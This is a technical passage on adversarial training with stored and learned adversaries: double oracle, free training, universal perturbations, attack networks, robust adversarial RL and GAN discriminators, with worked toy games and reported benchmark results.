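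One remedy is the double oracle algorithm, which keeps each player's earlier best responses. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to adversarial training. The algorithm finds the equilibrium mixture of the stored moves, then computes each player's best response to the other's mixture and stores that too. In the toy game, it soon stores x = ±1 and y = ±1 and plays each value with equal probability, for an average payoff of zero. Mixing protects the model only if the attacker chooses y before x is drawn. An attacker who sees x first can still obtain a payoff of 1.

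### A linear game that does not converge

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that full replies can also fail to converge in a simple classification problem. The label y is 1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The adversary may shift each feature by at most ε. The payoff is

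E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin. The second keeps the weights small.

The worst attack has a closed form, −yε sign(w), which shifts every feature against its weight. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the adversary can move its class averages to or past zero.

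Suppose μᵢ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and the current weight on the feature is positive. The attack subtracts 0.02 from the feature in class 1 and adds 0.02 in class −1, so the averages change from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.01 and 0.01. The feature still predicts the label, but with the opposite sign, so the best classifier for the attacked data gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the next attack shifts the feature the other way, so the class 1 average becomes 0.03 and the new weight is positive or zero. A weight on a non-robust feature therefore never keeps its sign from one round to the next.

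It follows that w changes in each round by at least the size of its non-robust part:

‖w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − w⁽ᵗ⁾‖² ≥ Σ (wᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)², summed over the non-robust features.

The weights can converge only if those on the non-robust features shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues show that this does not happen when the data has one robust feature that is sometimes wrong and many weak features that are informative together. Their non-convergence theorem requires ε to be more than twice the mean of each weak feature, the variances to be bounded, and both λ and the number of weak features to be large enough.

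The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the adversary shifts each robust feature by the full ε but each non-robust feature only by its own mean, so that both class averages of the non-robust feature become zero. The model then gives that feature zero weight because it is useless for classification. Every shift of the feature now gives the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to change. This corresponds to y = 0 in the toy game, one of many tied best responses at x = 0. The closed-form attack picks a different best response. It leaves the feature unchanged because the sign of zero is zero, so the feature is informative again and the next classifier can use it.

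#### Substituting the attack into the loss

The alternative is to insert the closed form into the payoff before minimizing, which gives

E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The substituted loss is the worst-case loss φ(w), including the penalty on the weights. Balcan and colleagues prove that its minimizer puts no weight on non-robust features. On synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time, training on the substituted loss gave 70% accuracy with and without an attack, while alternating training gave 100% on clean data and 0% under attack.

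Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1. With ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per attack, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the substituted loss. When they varied the number of model steps per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one step. Alternating training lost 10% with two steps and almost 20% with three, while the substituted loss improved slightly as the number of steps grew.

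Balcan and colleagues call the result for one step surprising, but it follows from Danskin's theorem. As long as no weight is zero, the gradient with the attack held fixed is the gradient of φ, so with one step per attack the two methods make the same update. They first differ at the second step, when alternating training still uses the attack computed for the earlier weights. The "pitfalls of adversarial training" in the paper's title therefore come mostly from keeping an attack too long. Their theorem assumes that the model fully minimizes its loss in every round, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

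### Eighty rounds on MNIST

Hamm and Mehra tested the same procedure on a neural network, alternating FGSM attacks and retraining for 80 rounds. The table gives error rates at their smallest perturbation size, 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. In the last row, a new attack was generated at every training step.

| Classifier | First attack | Latest attack in training | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
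| Before retraining | 44.6% | – | 44.6% |
| After one round | 1.0% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| After two rounds | 31.1% | 0.9% | 44.2% |
| After 80 rounds | 2.8% | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| New attack at every step | 4.4% | – | 1.9% |

The first retraining almost eliminated errors on the old attack but made the network barely more resistant to a fresh one. The second raised the error on the original attack back up from 1.0% to 31.1%. Eighty rounds helped, but the network still made about six times as many errors on a fresh attack as the network trained against a new attack at every step. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the retraining rounds also mixed in clean images.

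The advantage of frequent attacks is less clear in the other results. At size 0.4 on MNIST, the network from round 80 had a slightly lower error on a fresh attack than the network trained with frequent attacks (3.1% against 4.2%). But it misclassified 68.8% of the images from the first attack, compared with 35.5% for the other network, so the 3.1% probably reflects a weakness of FGSM rather than a low φ. On CIFAR-10, 40 rounds of retraining gave a higher error on a fresh attack than frequent attacks did at size 0.05 (58.8% against 45.6%), but a lower one at size 0.08 (33.8% against 48.5%).

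### "Free" adversarial training

A cheaper way to keep up with the model is to store the perturbation and correct it a little at each update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, did this with almost no extra computation. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the model's parameters can also give the gradient for the input, so one pass can update both players:

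1. Add the stored perturbation δ to the current batch, and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Take a descent step on the model.
3. Set δ to clip(δ + ε sign(g), −ε, ε), where g is the input gradient from the first step.
4. Repeat m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and keep δ.

To keep the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training, they divide the number of epochs by m.

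The method stores one perturbation per batch position rather than per image, and never resets it. When a new batch arrives, the model first trains on perturbations computed for other images. The attack adapts to the new images quickly because its step size is ε, so a pixel's perturbation can move from the wrong limit to the right one in two updates.

Even this short delay widens the model's swings in the toy game. Suppose the model's step size is 0.1 and the game starts at x = 0.05 and y = 1. Against a best-response adversary, x alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. Under the free rule, y changes by 1 at a time and responds to the x from before the model's latest step, so x swings between −0.15 and 0.15 in a cycle of eight steps. This swing is three times as wide, but it still shrinks in proportion to the model's step size.

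On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the delay did not visibly reduce robustness. With m = 8, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step PGD network of Mądry and colleagues, and training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. With m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.9%. More repeats give the attack more steps on each image, but they also make the model train on the same few images many times in a row. Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

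ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. At ε = 4, a 50-layer network trained with free training had 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. This was about 4.5 points less than the same size of network trained with two-step PGD, which took about three and a half times as long. A 152-layer network trained with free training almost matched the PGD network's accuracy, and took 2.4 times as long to train as the 50-layer free-training network.

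*Fast is better than free*, whose one-step method starts each attack from scratch, reports that free training still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10. However, researchers continue to use free training, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all its adversarially trained models.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker adds to every image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed training against one in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), alternating updates to the network and the perturbation. The adversary stores only δ, which is the size of one image and carries over between updates for the whole run. This is a learned adversary with δ as its parameters w, but a very simple one, because its output does not depend on the input.

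The objective also changes. The adversary now maximizes the average loss over one shared δ, which can never exceed the average of the separate maxima:

max over δ of E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)] = φ(θ)

A single perturbation shared by all inputs can be much weaker than separate attacks on each input. Suppose the inputs are 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the model predicts the sign of the input, and the perturbation δ can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. Separate attacks push every input across zero, so robust accuracy is 0%. A shared δ can push only one class across, which leaves accuracy at 50% if the classes are equally common. Low loss under a universal perturbation therefore doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker who perturbs each image separately, even if the adversary finds the best shared δ exactly. One perturbation per class would be enough in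 this example, as it would in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, where the worst attack depends only on the label.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists three later methods that use a universal perturbation as the starting point for a one-step attack on each image, and a fourth that starts from gradient information accumulated during training. The stored information only sets the starting point, so the final attack still depends on the image and the current model.

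*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that stores even less. It starts every attack from fresh random noise and carries only one number from batch to batch. That number is a running estimate of how close to linear the loss is, and it sets the maximum step size of the next attack.

### Perturbations carried across epochs

The most direct way to store attacks is to keep a separate perturbation for each training image and resume the attack from it in the next epoch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the model changes little enough between epochs for this to work. Attacks on the models from the three preceding epochs transferred to the current model with transfer ratios above 0.93 for both error rate and loss. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs reached the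 same loss as an ordinary 12-step attack.

Training usually crops and flips each image at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the new version of the image. Zheng and colleagues therefore reverse the transformation before they store the perturbation. The model also changes drastically early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later, so Zheng and colleagues discard all stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and start again from small random noise. They never reset them in 60 epochs on MNIST.

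The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step PGD | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 |
| Ten-step PGD | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| Stored perturbations, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| Stored perturbations, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

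Storing the perturbations did not reduce robust accuracy here and seems to have increased it, though some of the gain may have another source. Ten-step training takes about the same time per epoch with or without storage, so the ten-step PGD baseline probably ran for about three times as many epochs, and PGD training tends to lose robust accuracy late in a run. The one-step baseline is also weak compared with the one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter. Aligning the perturbations clearly mattered, because without the reversal the one-step version fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

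MNIST gives clearer evidence that attacks accumulate. The attack step was 0.01 and ε was 0.3, so a single step could move a pixel only one-thirtieth of the allowed distance. Storing attacks raised the robust accuracy of one-step training from 15.82% to 96.31%, about the same as 40-step PGD training, and took 297 seconds compared with 3,933 for PGD.

The price is memory. For CIFAR-10, the adversary's state is about 154 million numbers, as many as the training images themselves contain.

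### How quickly the state catches up

In all these methods the model's update depends on what the adversary has stored as well as on θ, so none of them strictly descends a fixed objective. How far they depart from one depends on how much the model changes while the attack catches up. If the model were fixed, the perturbations in free training would catch up within a few repeats of a batch. In the one-step method of Zheng and colleagues, the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 pixel needs about four epochs to move from one limit to the other, because the attack's step is about half of ε. These methods are close to a best-response adversary when the model changes little in the time the attack needs to catch up. In the rounds of full retraining, the attack stays fixed until the model has finished adapting to it. A universal perturbation can catch up completely and still be a poor guide to φ, because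 it solves a different maximization.

A stored attack that catches up with the model may still reach a local maximum that is not the worst case. In the one-pixel loss f = 1 + θδ + δ² used earlier, with δ between −1 and 1, suppose θ = 0.5 and the stored perturbation is δ = −1. This is a local maximum, so further small steps don't move the attack. The gradient with respect to θ is δ = −1, so descent raises θ. As θ goes from 0.5 toward 2, the loss under the stored attack falls from 1.5 toward 0, while the worst-case loss rises from 2.5 toward 4. Fresh random starts would avoid this, because more than half of them would end at δ = 1 and the average update would lower θ.

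*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an interpretability method that trains against a single set of adversarial values, which it keeps across batches and updates with three ascent steps on each. The paper calls this efficient but "not principled", since the main optimizer could trap the adversary in a local extremum and make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, the method therefore uses new adversarial values for every batch and takes more ascent steps than in training.

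## Adversaries that are themselves trained networks

An attack network stores a single set of weights w that produces a perturbation for any image, including new ones, instead of a separate perturbation for each image.

AttNet, the attack network of Hamm and Mehra, has three fully connected layers of 300 units each. Its input is the image together with the correct label, which FGSM also uses and which makes the attack easier to learn. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, give their attack network only the image and build the limit on pixel changes into its last layer:

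δ_w(x) = ε tanh(h_w(x))

Here h_w is the rest of the network. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so every output is an allowed perturbation and needs no projection.

The attacker learns by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for its weights is

∇w L = Dᵀ ∇δ L,

where D holds the derivatives of the perturbation with respect to w. The factor ∇δ L is the same input gradient that a PGD attack follows. PGD uses it to change one image's perturbation, while the attack network uses it to change w, which alters the perturbations of all the other images too. This saves work if the images share weaknesses, but otherwise an improvement on one image can undo an improvement on another. The tanh layer can also slow the attacker down. Its slope is only 0.02 where its output is 0.99, so a pixel close to the wrong limit takes a long time to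 switch.

### The same model gets different updates

The model's gradient, ∇θ L(θ, x + δ_w(x), y), depends on the attacker's parameters w. Two training runs that reach the same θ with different attackers therefore take different steps, even after averaging over the data. The answer to the first of the three questions is no, because although the joint payoff f(θ, w) is fixed, the model descends it with w held at its latest value, and each attacker update changes that function of θ.

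In the toy game with payoff xy, let y stand for w, and start at x = 1 and y = 0. If both players take equal, very small steps, (x, y) follows the rotation described earlier around the circle x² + y² = 1. The worst-case loss |x| falls to 0 and returns to 1 twice on every lap. Each lap also crosses x = 0.5 twice. The update lowers x at the crossing where y = 0.87 and raises it at the one where y = −0.87.

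Steps of a realistic size can do worse. If both players move simultaneously with step size η, then

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so without the limit on y the path spirals outward. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and the radius grows by 37%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, run this game from the same starting point with a step of 0.0001 and describe the path as a circle. Strictly, it also spirals outward, but only by about 0.03% per lap. With y limited to between −1 and 1, the growth stops, and for η = 0.1 the model keeps swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1.

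If the adversary instead responds to the model's new x, as in the alternating loop, x² − ηxy + y² stays constant and the path is an ellipse. A smaller step would bring the model closer to the minimum against a best-response adversary, but in all of these cases it only makes each lap take more steps.

#### Damping the cycle

Wang and Yu add the same penalty as Hamm and Mehra, (γ/2)‖∂f/∂w‖², to the model's loss. In the toy game ∂f/∂y = x, so the model's update becomes

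x ← x − η(y + γx).

The new term pulls x toward zero whatever y is. With simultaneous small steps, the path spirals inward if γ is larger than η. For γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the distance to the origin shrinks by about 2% per step on average. If γ equals η, the path is a closed ellipse again.

Wang and Yu use a penalty to discourage model updates that the attacker's next step could easily undo. The penalty is zero wherever the attacker's gradient is zero, so it does not move the equilibrium. It makes training more likely to converge, but training still has no fixed objective because the model's update depends on the attacker's weights, w.

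### Two gaps below the worst-case loss

An attack network can fall short of the worst case in two ways:

f(θ, w) ≤ max over w of f(θ, w) ≤ φ(θ)

The first inequality leaves a gap when the current weights are not the best ones for that network. The second leaves a gap when no choice of weights produces the worst perturbation for every image. Wang and Yu state the middle quantity as an objective. They argue that it is closer to the threat from an attacker who does not know the classifier's parameters, since their generator never sees them.

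To estimate the middle quantity, one can freeze the classifier and train a new attack network against it. Hamm and Mehra did this with a network called AttNet, attacking MNIST classifiers that they had hardened against FGSM. Low FGSM error was again misleading. With pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the classifier from 80 rounds of retraining misclassified 11.7% of images under a fresh FGSM attack and 78.6% under AttNet. Their best FGSM-trained classifier, which used the sensitivity penalty, misclassified 2.5% under FGSM and 49.8% under AttNet. With changes of up to 0.2, these figures were 2.7% and 95.6%.

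They then trained classifiers against AttNet itself, once with plain alternating updates and once with the penalty added, a method they call minimax training. The table gives error rates on MNIST. For the AttNet columns, they trained a new attack network against the finished classifier.

| Largest pixel change | AttNet, alternating | AttNet, minimax | FGSM, alternating | FGSM, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
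| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 89.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 7.9% |

At 0.4, alternating training failed almost completely against the kind of attacker it had trained with. The new attacker had the same architecture as the old one, so the limits of the network class cannot explain this. Better weights for AttNet existed, and training had not prepared the classifier for them. The penalty cut the error by more than half, to 36.4%, which is still high. The differences are slight at the smaller sizes, and the results are single figures without error ranges.

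On CIFAR-10 the second gap was the problem, because classifiers trained against AttNet learned to resist AttNet and almost nothing else. Their error under a new AttNet was 24% to 27%, close to an ordinary classifier's 22% on clean images. Under FGSM their error was 72% to 78%, compared with 77% to 82% for the ordinary classifier. The penalty made no consistent difference. AttNet was probably too small for the task, since it has to compute changes to 3,072 numbers from 300 hidden values. Even against an undefended classifier at perturbation size 0.05, it caused an error of only 50.4%, while FGSM caused 76.6%.

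#### Would a larger attack network be enough?

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) proves that large enough ReLU networks can approximate the ideal attack on a given model as closely as desired, except on a small fraction of inputs. The number of parameters the theorem requires grows like ε^(−d/s), where ε is the allowed error, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data and s measures the smoothness of the attack. With d = 10 and s = 1, halving the error multiplies that number by about a thousand.

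Haldar and Song's theorem shows only that a network can imitate a continuous version of PGD, which, like PGD itself, may miss the loss's global maximum. They construct the ideal attack by following the loss uphill from the original input, and their proof checks conditions that any sufficiently curved local maximum satisfies. The theorem also applies only to a fixed model, so the attack network must learn a new function whenever θ changes. In their experiments on small two-dimensional datasets, classifiers trained against an attack network were about as robust as PGD-trained ones, and sometimes more so.

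A stronger attacker does not always train a more robust classifier, either. Wang and Yu tried four generators on CIFAR-10. Two took the image as input, one took only random numbers, and one took only the label, which amounts to ten fixed patterns. When trained against an undefended classifier, the wider image generator reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6.1%, the label generator to 11.2% and the random one to 45.3%. But when each generator was trained alongside a new classifier, the four classifiers' accuracy under PGD ranged only from 33.4% to 37.7%, and the one trained with the label generator was the most accurate. Wang and Yu conclude that step sizes and the number of updates affect the result more than the generator's architecture does.

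In their main experiments, they took five ascent steps on each batch for every classifier update, because the classifier otherwise overpowered the generator. The table compares the resulting classifiers with the ones they trained with PGD.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% |
| MNIST | Attack network | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% |
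| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack network | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |

On CIFAR-10, training against the attack network appears to give higher accuracy than the PGD baseline, but that baseline is well below the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reached under a seven-step attack. The large drop in accuracy from FGSM to ten-step PGD also suggests that a longer attack would lower the 44.28% further.

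### Attackers that see the model's gradient

An attack network that receives only the image has no information about the current classifier beyond what training has stored in the attack network's own weights. Jiang and colleagues therefore also gave their attack network the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. In a third version, the attack network runs twice, and the second pass uses a new gradient computed at the image perturbed by the first pass. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

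| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Network, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| The same network, two passes | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 1,311 |

Training against the image-only attacker produced no robustness, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The penalty and the extra ascent steps may explain the difference from Wang and Yu's 44.28%, but the two experiments also used different classifiers and training schedules.

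The toy game shows why the gradient helps. The slope of xy with respect to y is x. If the attacker sees the sign of x and plays y = w sign(x), with w between −1 and 1, the payoff is w|x|. Its slope in w is |x|, which is never negative, so gradient ascent raises w until it reaches 1, where it stays. The attacker then plays the best response to every x, and the model descends |x| as it would against a best-response adversary. The attacker's parameters still persist, but they store a rule for using the gradient, which stays correct when the model changes, unlike the attack itself, which an image-only attacker has to store in w.

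Giving the attack network the gradient as an input makes the attack depend directly on θ, which complicates the updates. This is partly why Wang and Yu used the image alone. With a gradient input, holding the perturbation fixed during the model's step also omits the term for how the perturbation changes with θ.

Some of the robustness figures should also be treated with caution. With a smaller gradient-fed attacker, Jiang and colleagues measured 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 42.72% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares class scores instead of maximizing the cross-entropy. For another variant, whose attacker makes one image's internal features resemble another's, they report 80.87% under 20-step PGD. That exceeds the best AutoAttack results of 2025, which came from models trained on far more data, so the PGD test was probably too weak.

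#### Learned attack optimizers

A learned optimizer replaces only the update rule of PGD. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) uses a small recurrent network that carries a hidden state between attack steps. At each of ten steps, the network receives the current gradient for one pixel value and returns the change to that value. The same network handles every pixel value and has 120 weights, compared with about 500,000 in an earlier convolutional attacker.

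The hidden state starts at zero for every new attack, so the adversary keeps only its 120 weights between model updates. Gradient ascent trains these weights to raise the loss across all steps of the attack, with later steps counting more. Xiong and Hsieh removed the constant terms from the network because they would keep changing a perturbation after it had reached a maximum of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

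On CIFAR-10, after training with the learned adversary, the lowest accuracy under any of Xiong and Hsieh's attacks was 42.89% for one classifier design, compared with 40.75% after PGD training. For a wider network it was 45.98%, compared with 45.13%. Training with the learned adversary took about twice as long. The gains may come more from better maximization than from using a learned adversary. In a separate MNIST test, Xiong and Hsieh kept PGD but searched for a good step size at each step, and robust accuracy rose from 87.33% to 88.71% with no learned adversary.

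### When the attack is itself a policy

Image attacks can follow a gradient to a strong perturbation within a few steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect reward by trial and error, an attack can be a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every situation. Finding the worst disturbance policy against a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and solving it again after every update of the agent would take a huge amount of computation.

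Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained both policies together instead, a method known as RARL. One policy, the protagonist, controls a simulated robot. The other applies forces to parts of the robot's body, such as the feet of a walker, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The payoff f is thus minus the protagonist's total reward. Training repeats two phases:

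1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulator, and improve the protagonist for a set number of iterations.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.

The protagonist and adversary policies both keep their parameters for the next round. Pinto and colleagues rejected a permanently fixed adversary because the protagonist could overfit to its actions. The learned adversary found non-obvious disturbances. For example, when a cart was moving quickly with a pole upright on top, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further.

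"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies per task and compared them with policies from ordinary training. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy earned more reward on a walking task (5,854 against 5,418) and a running task (5,444 against 5,093), but slightly less on hopping and swimming. RARL policies also performed better when mass and friction changed, and when a new adversary was trained against the frozen policy. The last test comes closest to measuring φ, though it uses the same kind of adversary that RARL trains with.

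Later methods tried to keep the protagonist from overfitting to the latest adversary. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) gives the adversary more memory by having it sometimes play its average past strategy, so that the protagonist also generalizes to other disturbances. Another approach trains against a group of adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested each finished policy against new adversaries trained from ten random seeds, and found that averaging over the whole group may reduce robustness. The policy's average score can stay high even if one adversary defeats it every time.

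#### Instability in a linear system

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) examines RARL in linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. Control theorists understand these problems well, yet RARL's greedy alternation between the two players can easily destabilize the system.

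A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A controller tries to keep a number x near zero by applying the correction −kx, and the adversary adds a push v, so the next state is (1 − k)x + v. The payoff at each step is

x² + 10(kx)² − 16v²,

which charges the controller for effort and the adversary for force. If the adversary never pushes, the best choice of k is about 0.27. Against that controller, a constant push of 1 eventually holds x at about 3.7. The adversary then gains 23.7 per step and pays 16, so its total payoff grows without limit. With k = 0.47, the same push holds x at only 2.1, which gains 14.5 and does not cover the cost. The worst-case loss is finite for this second controller and infinite for the first, even though the first is the best response to an adversary that does nothing.

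Zhang, Hu and Başar proposed other training schemes in response. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) described their method as a double loop of policy gradient updates that keeps the controller robustly stabilizing while it adapts, but objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice.

The same problem can occur in nonlinear systems. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Such an adversary can bias the situations the protagonist experiences during training and even make the protagonist less robust.

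*Taming the Adversary* (2026) also attributes RARL's instability to adversaries that converge faster than the protagonist and become too aggressive. It replaces the payoff with the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. In the linear example, without the penalty on force, a constant push gives a long-run ratio of 23.7 for the first controller and 14.5 for the second. Doubling the push quadruples both the cost and the squared disturbance, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder. The protagonist now trains on a different stated loss, which measures how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance instead of how much damage a disturbance of a given size can do.

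## Generative adversarial networks and the optimal discriminator

Much of what researchers know about learned adversaries comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The model is a generator, which turns random noise z into an artificial sample G(z), such as an image. The adversary is a discriminator, which takes a sample x and returns a probability D(x) that it is real. With θ for the generator's parameters and w for the discriminator's, the payoff is

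f(θ, w) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second over noise. The discriminator raises f by giving high probabilities to real samples and low ones to generated samples. The generator lowers f by producing samples that get a high probability. The discriminator acts as an adversary by supplying the loss that the generator trains on, whereas an attack on a classifier alters the classifier's inputs.

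### The optimal discriminator

Hold the generator fixed, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of a sample x under the real data and under the generator. That sample contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the payoff. The slope in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Suppose the samples are coin tosses, the real coin is fair, and the generator produces heads 80% of the time. The best discriminator then returns 0.5/1.3 = 0.38 for heads and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for tails.

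Substituting D* into the payoff gives the worst-case loss. Let m be the average of p and q, and let KL(p‖m) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since D* = p/2m and 1 − D* = q/2m,

φ(θ) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, half the sum of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions that do not overlap, so φ lies between −1.39 and 0. In the coin example, φ is −1.28.

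The formula no longer contains the discriminator, just as the formula for logistic regression no longer contained the attack. It is now a fixed loss that is lowest when the generator matches the data distribution exactly.

### What the convergence proof covers

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that q converges to p if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of q improves φ. Their argument parallels Danskin's theorem. For any fixed discriminator, the payoff is linear in q, so φ is convex in q and the gradient at the maximizing discriminator is a subgradient of φ. Since φ has only one minimum in q, small enough updates reach it.

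The generator's updates have to be small. In the coin example, with the discriminator frozen at 0.38 and 0.71, the payoff rises with the share of heads at a slope of 0.77, which is also the slope of φ. A small step toward fewer heads is therefore correct. But a generator that fully minimized its loss against this frozen discriminator would produce only tails. GANs often have a similar failure called mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the data.

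The proof assumes that training adjusts q directly, but real training adjusts network weights, and φ need not be convex in those. Suppose half the real data lies at −1 and half at 1, and the generator places every sample at a single point θ. Then φ is −0.95 at θ = −1 and at θ = 1, and 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent started at θ = 0.5 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. An exact discriminator still gives the generator a fixed objective, but gradient descent may be unable to minimize it. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to network weights, and appeal instead to how well such networks perform in practice.

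Training the discriminator to its optimum at every step would have taken too much computation and overfitted a finite dataset, so Goodfellow et al. (2014) took one discriminator step per generator step and kept the discriminator's weights between steps. The discriminator in their experiments was therefore a learned adversary rather than the best-response adversary described in their theory.

### Too good a discriminator

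Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked what would happen if the discriminator did get close to its optimum. A generator with 100 noise inputs can only reach an at most 100-dimensional part of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and real images probably occupy a low-dimensional part of it too. Two such sets almost never have more than a negligible overlap. A perfect discriminator therefore exists. It returns 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones, and its output is constant around almost all of them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, even if every generated image is very close to a real one.

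They also proved a bound for discriminators that are merely good. If D and its slope are within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient has a norm below

Mε/(1 − ε),

where M limits how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. To test this, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. The norm of the generator's gradient fell quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

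In adversarial training of classifiers, a more exact adversary brings the updates closer to the gradient of a useful loss. In a GAN, a more exact discriminator brings the generator's updates closer to the gradient of φ, but that gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### The non-saturating loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that the generator's gradients are weak early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects poor samples. They suggested that the generator minimize −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). The discriminator computes the probability that a sample is real as D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. The slope with respect to s has size D for the original loss and 1 − D for the new one. When D is 0.01, the slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.99.

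With this non-saturating loss, the game is no longer zero-sum. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what the generator follows if the discriminator is optimal and stays fixed during the generator's step. When both distributions have densities, the update is the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q).

"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" shows that, with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating generator loss has the same gradient as KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q), where p is the data distribution and q is the generator's. The paper treats the minus sign as a fault because the second term pushes the two distributions apart. But the whole expression equals 2 KL(m‖p), where m = (p + q)/2, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. An optimal discriminator would therefore still give the generator a fixed objective with the right minimum, although that objective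 is not the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

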